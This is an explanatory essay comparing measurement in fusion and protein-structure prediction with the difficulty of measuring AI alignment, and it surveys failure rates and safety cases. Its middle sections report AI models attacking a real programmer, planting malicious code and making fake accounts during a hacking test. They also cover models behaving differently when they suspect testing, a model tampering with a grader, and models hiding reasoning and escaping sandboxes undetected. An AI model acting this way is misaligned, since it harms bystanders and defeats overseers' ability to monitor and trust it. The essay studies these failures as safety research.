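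When a model scores above 90 in CASP, its remaining disagreements with the experimental structure can come from errors in the experiment. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe an analysis of seven targets from 2020 in which small regions of the best models disagreed with the experimental structure. Of the 105 residues involved, 64 lay near contacts between neighbouring molecules in the crystal, and the models of those regions may well be closer to the protein's shape in a living cell. For another target, the best models fitted the raw measurements better than the experimental structure did. CASP's score treats the experimental structure as ground truth, an answer established independently of the predictions, so the score stops being a meaningful measure of accuracy once the predictions are as good as that structure.

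### Predicting a structure and explaining folding

GDT_TS scores only a protein's final shape, not how the chain reaches it or how the protein moves afterwards. Bouatta and colleagues therefore separate structure prediction from other problems also called protein folding. One of these is a paradox that Cyrus Levinthal raised in the 1960s. If a chain of 100 residues tried shapes at random, it would need about 10⁵² years to find the right one, yet most proteins with a single compact unit fold within seconds or less. Knowing the final structure does not explain this speed. In their view, AlphaFold2 most resembles a powerful new laboratory technique, which produces structures without necessarily advancing understanding of how they form.

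Lupas and colleagues think that the demand for understanding "boil[s] down to semantics". In their view, the basic problem was to deduce a structure from a sequence, and AlphaFold2 does so for most proteins. They accept that a sequence also determines how a protein folds, how it moves and which partners it binds, and that AlphaFold2 left these questions open. The two groups agree about what the program can do, and disagree mainly about which problem should be called the protein-folding problem.

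AlphaFold may have learned some of the physics. In an experiment described by Kovalevskiy and colleagues, Roney and Ovchinnikov gave the program candidate structures for a protein but withheld the sequences of related proteins. Ranking the candidates by the program's confidence put them almost in order of their true accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.925, where 1 would be a perfect match. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that AlphaFold had learned an energy function, a rule for judging how well a sequence suits a shape. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, point out that AlphaFold can also predict a small fraction of natural proteins well without any related sequences.

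What it has learned seems incomplete, though. One of the 2024 targets was a shortened piece of a viral protein. In the laboratory structure, part of the chain folds back and joins a flat sheet, but most teams predicted it would stick out as a helix. Yuan and colleagues suspect that cutting the protein short changed its fold, and that current programs respond too little to such cuts. A crystallographer who needs a starting model doesn't need an explanation of folding, because the X-ray data will show whether the model works. An explanation matters more to someone who wants to know how an altered protein will behave and has no experiment to check the prediction against.

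### New tasks after 2020

CASP's organisers responded to AlphaFold2 by dropping two categories from the contest: contact prediction and refinement, in which teams tried to improve a model that was already roughly right (Rosignoli, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024, *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold*). They had added refinement in 2008 because they believed that atomic accuracy would require simulating the forces between atoms. AlphaFold2 reached that accuracy without this step. The main score did not depend on any such theory, so a method that nobody had expected could still score well.

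For the 2022 round, Kretsch, Rangan and colleagues (2023) list new categories, including RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, proteins bound to small molecules such as drugs, and proteins that switch between several shapes. Predictions of protein complexes improved greatly that year. Two years later, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, wrote of CASP16 that "things seem to have stalled". Predictions of single chains had little room left to improve, and for every target at least one team submitted a model with the right fold. For complexes, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. Almost all RNA models were poor unless a related structure was already known. The most likely reason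 is a shortage of training data, since the public archive gained just 116 structures containing only RNA in 2024.

Predictions for flexible molecules are hard to score as well as to make. In a 2024 challenge on a short, floppy link between two parts of a bacterial protein, teams submitted up to 1,000 shapes each, and assessors compared them with laboratory data from X-ray scattering and magnetic resonance. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those that best fitted the X-ray data did not rank highly on the magnetic resonance data. A submitted shape that matches none seen in experiments may be wrong, or it may be real but not yet observed.

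For CASP17, held in 2026, the organisers sought targets that current programs get wrong. As a rule of thumb, they told laboratories that a protein is probably too easy for CASP if AlphaFold3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold2, can produce a high-quality model of it. The categories announced in CASP (2026) include antibodies bound to their targets, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, flexible molecules, and single proteins that are unusually large or have few known relatives. Choosing targets this way keeps the contest useful, but it makes average scores harder to compare between rounds, because scores could fall even as the programs improve.

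The results came out when the teams met in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several tasks, including single proteins, complexes and immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best structure. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so we cannot tell from it whether the plateau of 2024 has ended.

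## Why alignment has no counterpart to these numbers

CASP could score a predicted protein structure because a laboratory had already determined the structure experimentally. Fusion teams can calculate scientific gain from two measurements of a single shot. Nobody has found a measure this simple for alignment. Some of the proposed reasons are that the field lacks good tools, but others would still hold if the tools were perfect.

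Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares AI safety with car safety. Crash tests give carmakers a pretty good idea of what would happen on the road. If the tests miss a fault, the result is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky wishes AI safety worked this way and gives four reasons why it may not.

Holden Karnofsky calls one obstacle to measuring AI safety the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping so well that he seemed unusually clean. An AI system that seems to have stopped deceiving people may only have become better at it. The King Lear problem is that a system that behaves well under human control may not do so once it could take control itself. It is named after the king who gave his power to daughters who behaved well only while he still had it. The lab mice problem is that researchers have to study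 today's systems to learn about more capable ones that don't exist yet. The first contact problem is that nobody has any experience of systems far more capable than people.

In the Armstrong analogy, the subject knows it is being tested. The King Lear and lab mice analogies both concern behaviour that nobody has observed, though Lear's daughters also knew they were being tested. The first contact analogy suggests that instruments and standards for weaker systems may fail for stronger ones. The comparison with cars raises a further difficulty, since AI developers may have to rule out a failure that carmakers could allow and learn from. Karnofsky's list does not address whose intentions a system should follow.

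### Situations nobody has observed

Calling a system aligned is a claim about what it would do in every situation it might encounter, including those where nobody checks. A test shows only what the system did in the situations tested, and there is no ground truth to compare with for the rest.

Protein-structure research has a milder version of this problem. People use AlphaFold for proteins whose structures no laboratory has determined, but a laboratory could usually determine any one of them given enough time, and CASP checks a sample of predictions this way. Fusion researchers calculate energy gain for a shot that has already happened, so they face the problem only when they use today's shots to predict how a future machine will perform.

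Scientists in every field use cases they have observed to draw conclusions about cases they haven't. AI researchers have an advantage in doing this because they can put a copy of a model back into the same situation as often as they like and change one detail at a time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, did this after one of its own tests went wrong.

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 targeted a real programmer unconnected to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a project the programmer maintained and created several fake accounts to push for its approval. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026),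 nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is AISI's full study of the incident. The researchers replayed the moment just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about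 the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section saying "do not attack", it continued in 3 of 25.

These replays revealed previously unobserved facts about Mythos 5, so researchers can recover some of the missing ground truth. They also showed that a model's answers don't reliably predict its conduct, so researchers can't simply ask it about situations they cannot stage. Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm a real person. But for three of those five, the gap between answers and conduct almost disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

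Replays can't cover every situation that matters. As Karnofsky points out, nobody can cleanly test whether a system would take control of the world if it had a real chance to.

### Whose intentions count

A system's alignment score depends on whose intentions the tester measures it against, because its developer, its users and the people it affects may want different things. AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given, without specifying whose intentions count.

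Even when that is clear, people never write down their intentions completely. The July exercise listed what was out of bounds, and Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the list implied every human-looking target was fake. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, nobody would think to put an unrelated programmer on such a list. Someone has to decide what an instruction covers beyond its words, and sensible people will sometimes disagree.

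Fusion and protein research had disputes of this kind too. The NIF's December 2022 shot had four different gains, depending on what counted as energy in and out, and biologists still disagree about which problem to call "protein folding". Neither dispute prevented measurement, because each side could state its definition and apply it to the same data. Alignment researchers could likewise score a system separately against its developer's rules and its users' requests. Many failures are also failures by anyone's standard. None of AISI, Anthropic or the maintainer wanted the attack, and OpenAI's o3 answered that its plan to tamper with a grader went against what its user intended.

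This objection works well for narrow failures, but it doesn't give the whole field a single target, because a change that raises a system's score for one person can lower it for another. In fusion, a shot that releases more fusion energy for the same input energy raises all four gains at once. But an AI system that becomes more obedient to a dishonest owner becomes worse for the owner's customers. Better testing wouldn't settle whether to call that progress, because that is a moral and political question.

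### A subject that can notice the test

Alignment researchers need to hide the test from the system they are testing, because the system may behave differently if it recognizes the test. A plasma behaves the same way whether or not anyone expects it to break a record, and a protein folds the same way whether or not it is a CASP target. The people in those fields could still cheat or fool themselves, which is why CASP hid the answers from the predictors.

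Karnofsky gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed some engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. He guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on real roads and by working out how the engines were programmed. Both are harder with AI, because nobody should test a system by giving it a real opportunity to overpower people, and researchers understand far less about how a model works inside than engineers understand about an engine.

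Current models often bring up the possibility that they are being tested. Researchers can find these remarks by searching the chain of thought, the text in which a model writes out its reasoning as it works. In one AISI test before its release, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that knowing about monitoring can change a model's behavior, since its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning once told that a monitor was watching.

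The AISI incident study shows how this complicates a seemingly good result. To find out whether the July attack was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a note describing earlier failed attempts, to test whether the model would attack an outsider instead. They ran every exercise two to five times on each of eight models and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

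| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
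| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5 did, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers read Opus 5.5's reasoning in the earlier replays, they found that this suspicion generally led it not to attack. Better alignment would therefore explain the fall in attacks, but so would better recognition of tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

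A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so comparing only the runs in which it wrote nothing about suspecting a test would not settle the matter. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, its answers identified a test of alignment in 45 percent of cases, though the question may have prompted some of those answers.

The two zeros in the table also mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would run into practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier.

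A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake without thinking that anyone is judging its conduct. This can make it behave worse, since an attack on a simulated person hurts nobody. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32 percent may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But models also mistake real settings for fake ones. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer in July as a persona invented for the exercise. When the researchers later asked it whether the maintainer was real, its most common bad argument was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers keep such files. OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal, real-world traffic.

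Researchers may be able to get round test awareness with more realistic tests, which AISI is working on, and with records of what models do when nobody has staged a test of their conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four such unstaged cases. Claude models were told in a contractor's hacking exercises that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them, and they broke into real systems. The exercises were designed to measure hacking skill, but they also showed how the models treated outsiders. Such records cover only the situations that happened to arise, however, and a more capable model needs fewer clues to recognise a staged test.

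### Instruments that weaken

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers often have one model read another's actions and chain of thought. This is reliable only if the monitored model needs to write down the reasoning that matters and doesn't disguise it.

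UK AISI reported in December 2026 that both conditions are weakening. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the institute's tests of models before release. In the technical report behind that summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the relevant properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

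One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about six minutes. In another experiment, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would hide anything in ordinary use.

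AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64 percent of all its runs. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. If it refused as often in that sandbox as it did overall, about one run in six there ended in an undetected escape. The newest model AISI tested, known only by the code name DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32 percent of its attempts.

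Fusion and protein research also had measures that stopped working as results improved. The triple product became misleading for the NIF's shots once the fuel ignited, and CASP's laboratory structures stop being a reliable standard once predictions are just as accurate. But these measures failed because researchers were succeeding, and fusion researchers could still measure energy gain. Alignment researchers could lose the use of the chain of thought before they solve the problem.

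There are reasons to think this won't happen. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, proposes a way to score monitorability and finds that reading a model's reasoning catches more than watching its actions alone. It also finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so developers may be able to keep models monitorable by building them to write out more of their reasoning. In AISI's sandbox tests, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Taylor gave a rating of "Not great, not terrible" when writing in a personal capacity about an earlier AISI report on oversight.

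*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) shares AISI's view that this kind of monitoring is weakening and proposes indicators that developers should publish. These would help outsiders follow the decline only if the indicators are sound. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) warns that tests of monitorability "are themselves proxies". A monitor that spots a planted clue in one test may still miss information that a model has deliberately left out or made up in another setting. Many models also score near the top or bottom of the scale on several of these tests, where the scores hardly distinguish between them. A monitorability score could therefore hold steady while real monitoring got worse.

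### A requirement that rises with capability

Break-even stays at a gain of 1 no matter how good lasers become, and errors in laboratory structures limit how high a GDT_TS score can usefully go. But how reliable an AI system needs to be depends on what it can do and what people let it do.

Anthropic described an early version of its Mythos model as both its "best-aligned model" to date and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the company explained this by comparing the model to a skilled mountain guide. Skilled guides are careful, but people hire them to go to dangerous places.

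A system can become more reliable and still cause more harm in total. Suppose it causes serious harm once in 10,000 tasks and does 1,000 tasks a day, which means one serious failure every ten days. Its successor is ten times more reliable, so its owners give it a hundred times as much work, and it now fails once a day. If the new tasks are also more important, each failure does more damage.

Capability can also raise the failure rate directly. In AISI's simulated exercises, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for the more capable Mythos 5, and from 0 to 7 to 32 percent across OpenAI's series. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in most runs, so its true rate may be higher. GPT-6 Astra mostly judged its surroundings to be fake. Still, Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical obstacles held back some of the weaker models. A more capable model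 with the same inclinations would overcome more of those obstacles.

Karnofsky's lab mice problem has changed since 2022, when he wrote that hardly any systems deceived their supervisors in the way he feared. Researchers now have a real example of a model creating fake accounts to mislead someone, but they still have to predict how the next, more capable system will behave. Fusion researchers had to make similar predictions, and their first estimate of the laser energy needed for ignition was far too low.

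A railway bridge has to be stronger than a footbridge, but engineers can measure the strength of both. People could likewise set a different alignment requirement for each system and each use. However, engineers measure a bridge's load and strength in the same units, while alignment researchers have no common unit for the temptations a system will meet and its ability to resist them. Even if they found one, they would have many thresholds rather than a single point at which the field had succeeded.

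### Proving possibility and excluding failure

The NIF's shot above break-even in December 2022 proved that laser fusion can produce a gain greater than 1. The years of failed shots before it don't weaken that result, because one example is enough to show that something is possible. But no number of good runs can prove that an AI system will never cause a serious failure, because that claim covers every situation the system will ever encounter, and a single bad run would refute it.

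Protein-structure prediction falls between fusion and alignment. CASP's organisers could call the problem largely solved even though some models were less accurate than experiments, because a poor model of one protein does little to make good models of others less useful. In alignment, one serious failure could outweigh thousands of successes, so an average would hide too much.

A clean result in an alignment test is hard to interpret. AISI tested whether four models would sabotage research, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports no confirmed cases. This is evidence about those models on those tasks, but it can't show that none of them would ever sabotage research.

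Anthropic's search for real break-ins shows how much work it takes to support a negative claim. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of model activity) and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

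That is much stronger evidence than the first scan, but it depends on the reviewer recognising misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's existing monitors would probably have missed one of the incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified.

A fair objection is that no safety field proves that failure is impossible. Airlines can't promise that no aircraft will ever crash, and regulators accept a low enough crash rate. Alignment researchers could likewise try to show that serious failures are rarer than some agreed limit, using the statistics of rare failures to work out how many trials they need.

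This replaces an impossible proof with an expensive one, but it assumes that the trials resemble real use. Unlike an aircraft, a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. The simplest calculations also assume that failures happen independently, but copies of a single model share the same flaws and could fail together. Regulators can learn from a plane crash because it leaves most of the world unharmed, which would not be true of the worst failures Karnofsky has in mind.

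Fusion will face a similar problem later. Energy gain could serve as a target because researchers were asking whether net energy was possible at all. A power plant operator will need the machine to work every day, which energy gain does not measure.

### How much of this is immaturity

Perhaps alignment lacks a number mainly because the field is young, and the difficulties above are normal for a science that has not yet developed its measurement tools. Protein researchers went more than thirty years after Anfinsen's experiment without an accepted blind test. AISI's primer says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

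The history of temperature is the best evidence for this view. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how scientists learned to measure temperature without an independent standard to check their thermometers against. Early thermometer makers filled glass tubes with mercury, alcohol or air, marked two fixed points such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the distance between them evenly. Thermometers with different fillings gave different readings between those points. To find out which substance expanded evenly with temperature, scientists would have needed to know the true temperature already.

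In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers by requiring only that those of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well, so he could prefer air without knowing the true temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat, without relying on any particular substance, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

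Alignment researchers could similarly check whether behaviour tests, readings of the chain of thought and searches of real records rank the same models in the same order. Where the methods disagree, researchers would learn which to distrust, as Regnault did with mercury. The gap between what Mythos 5 said about the attack and what it did is one such finding, because it shows that a model's answers are a poor guide to its behaviour.

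The comparison with thermometry has limits. Regnault could treat agreement between thermometers as a good sign because hot air cannot detect that it is being measured and change its behaviour. If a model can detect tests, several different tests could all give the same wrong answer. Thermometry also produced a scale with no point that marks the science of heat as complete. If alignment research follows the same path, it will gain a way to measure progress, but people will still have to choose a threshold.

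Immaturity also explains some of the six difficulties much better than others.

| Difficulty | In fusion? | In protein-structure research? | Could better methods remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved situations | Only in predicting future machines | Yes, but laboratories can check | Partly, except where a test would be too dangerous |
| Whose intentions count | Mildly, in the choice between gains | Mildly, in what "folding" means | No |
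| The subject notices the test | No | No | Perhaps |
| Instruments weaken | Mildly, after ignition | Mildly, near experimental accuracy | Perhaps |
| The requirement rises | For cost, but not for break-even | No | No, though people can set one for each use |
| Failure has to be excluded | Not for gain, but for a power plant | Hardly | No, though tests may limit the likely rate |

The field of alignment can't have a single measurable target, because people will keep wanting different things from AI systems and using them for work with different risks. But someone can still set a narrower, measurable target by stating the system, its use and the failure rate they will accept.

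Test awareness is the most pressing of the problems that better methods might solve, because the solutions to several of the others depend on solving it. Replays, failure rates and comparisons between instruments are informative only if a model behaves the same way during a test as outside it. More realistic tests may make that assumption safer, but a model could still be behaving well in them because it has recognised the test.

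## Ways to define "aligned enough"

A company has to decide whether to release an AI system before the field of alignment as a whole has succeeded. It needs to know whether that system is aligned enough, meaning sufficiently aligned for a stated use at a level of risk someone has accepted. Researchers have tried to make "aligned enough" testable by defining it as a maximum failure rate, a structured argument for safety, a description of the outcome people want, fitness for a particular job, or a mathematical limit on how much worse the system may do than an ideal one.

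Readers can compare these proposals by asking whether people can check the condition before they use the system, who justifies the threshold, and whether the condition still works for a more capable system.

### A failure rate

Suppose testers give an AI system n tasks and it never fails. They would like to know how high its true failure rate could still be. If the system has a probability p of failing on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. This gets smaller as p gets larger. The usual convention is to look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

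(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Any higher failure rate would make the clean run rarer still, so the testers can rule it out with 95 percent confidence. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide to planning small medical trials, gives the exact formula for the limit, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If none of 10 patients has side effects, the exact upper limit on the side-effect rate is 26 percent, compared with 30 percent under the rule of three. With 100 patients, the two differ by less than 0.05 percentage points.

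If a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably no higher than about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 3,000 failures, and the test can't rule this out, though the true number might be zero.

Some failures are bad enough that people want a low chance of even one over the system's whole life. If each action has probability p of causing such a failure, the chance of at least one in N actions is about N times p, as long as that product is small. Keeping it below 1 percent over a billion actions requires p to be below 10⁻¹¹. By the rule of three, showing that p is this low takes 300 billion trials without a failure, or 300 for every action the system will ever take. This ratio is the same for any number of actions, so planning a smaller release reduces the total number of trials needed but not the number per action.

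AI testers have an advantage over aircraft testers because they can run many copies at once. At one trial per second, a million copies would finish 300 billion trials in three and a half days, compared with about 9,500 years for a single copy. At one cent per trial, this would cost $3 billion. But many of the failures that worry researchers appear only after hours of work on a task, and someone has to check each result.

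The calculation also rests on assumptions that are harder to meet. The trials have to be independent and resemble real use, which isn't the case if the model can tell it is being tested or if users look for ways to make it misbehave. The testers have to recognise every failure, and the system has to stay the same. If a developer finds a failure and retrains the model, the result is a new system and the count of trials starts again. Without retraining, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n after one failure.

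Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could confirm the reliability figures that designers wrote into requirements. The most quoted figure, for civil aircraft, was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even this strict limit allows about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

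They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is. After watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of it surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure for some time has even odds of running that long again. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must therefore first watch the program run that long, which takes about 114,000 years. Someone who already trusts the program can test it for less time, but most of their confidence then comes from that earlier trust and not from the test. In one example, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test essentially has to believe in the million before the test begins.

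Littlewood and Strigini then looked for evidence that could justify such trust. Past success with the same development method is only weak evidence. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90 percent after eight. Developers can also have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. In experiments, this helped, but far less than it would have if the versions failed independently, because some inputs are hard for everybody. AI developers who use one model to check another have the same problem, especially if they trained both in similar ways.

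The two found no way to confirm such high reliability, and blamed a shortage of evidence that better statistics couldn't fix. They described two ways regulators dealt with the problem. Civil aviation authorities had stopped asking for a numerical failure rate for software and judged it by whether engineers had followed good practice. British nuclear inspectors instead barred a plant's designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the designers had to use separate protection to provide any further reliability the plant needed. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands.

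Tests that record only pass or fail also lose information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recovered some of it by measuring how close a model came to failing. They generated requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, such as chlorine gas, and estimated the probability that each would produce a harmful answer, even for requests the model almost always refused. The highest probability in a batch rose predictably with batch size. Each tenfold increase in requests shrank the magnitude of that probability's logarithm by roughly the same fraction.

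Suppose the most effective of 100 requests works once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of requests grows tenfold. If the same happens over the next two tenfold increases, the exponent reaches about −1.8. The testers could then forecast, without having seen a harmful answer, that the most effective of 100,000 requests would work about once in 60 attempts.

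Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also forecast how readily a model given various instructions would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though they caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely. Their method extends a test by a factor of up to a thousand, but it assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, and they point out that attackers adapt. It would also miss a model that misbehaves only on a cue absent from the test, because the test would contain no near misses to extrapolate from.

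People can check a failure rate in advance if the failure is fairly common and easy to recognise. Statistics can't determine what rate is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm each failure does and who bears it. A result for one model also doesn't carry over to a more capable one, which needs its own tests and probably a stricter limit.

### An argument for safety

The aviation authorities who gave up on a failure rate for software instead approved aircraft by judging how engineers had built the software. A safety case turns this kind of judgement into an explicit argument that others can inspect. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed.

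*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to AI. It defines a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if its developer deploys it in a specific setting. The estimated probability of catastrophe over a set period has to fall below an acceptable threshold (the paper's example is 0.1 percent). The developer describes the whole system, including its monitors and the people who review its output, and lists the unacceptable outcomes. The developer then argues that the system's parts are unlikely to cause any of these outcomes, individually or together.

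Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the restrictions around the system would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

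They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable. Only trustworthiness is directly about alignment. A weak or well-guarded system could satisfy one of the first two arguments while being badly misaligned, so a system can be safe enough without being aligned enough. They also rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. No argument got the highest rating on all three.

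A threshold of 0.1 percent per release can still allow a much larger total risk. If several companies made twenty releases in a year, each at that threshold and independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2 percent. Somebody therefore has to consider the total risk as well as the risk from each release, and a company writing a safety case for its own model has little reason to consider the total.

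Specialists in older safety-critical industries think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished, and conclude that it is safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft are safe mainly because engineers made careful choices throughout their design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the argument for their safety. By that standard, an AI safety case should start before training and cover choices such as whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

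Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes paperwork for a decision someone has already made. Clymer and colleagues had a similar worry and suggested that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing against the safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have already examined and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

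AI companies now write documents of this kind for real models. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument in eight numbered claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves. Another is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm.

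Readers can check an argument like this step by step, which they can't do with a single score. But verbal grades such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are hard to combine into an overall estimate. If a conclusion depended on four independent claims, each with a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66 percent. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly in larger models. The possibility of sudden changes makes it risky to reuse the argument for a successor model.

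### An outcome

Failure rates and safety cases are about a particular system. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith instead describes the situation people would be in if they had solved the problem. His definition concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than any human expert at nearly every mental task.

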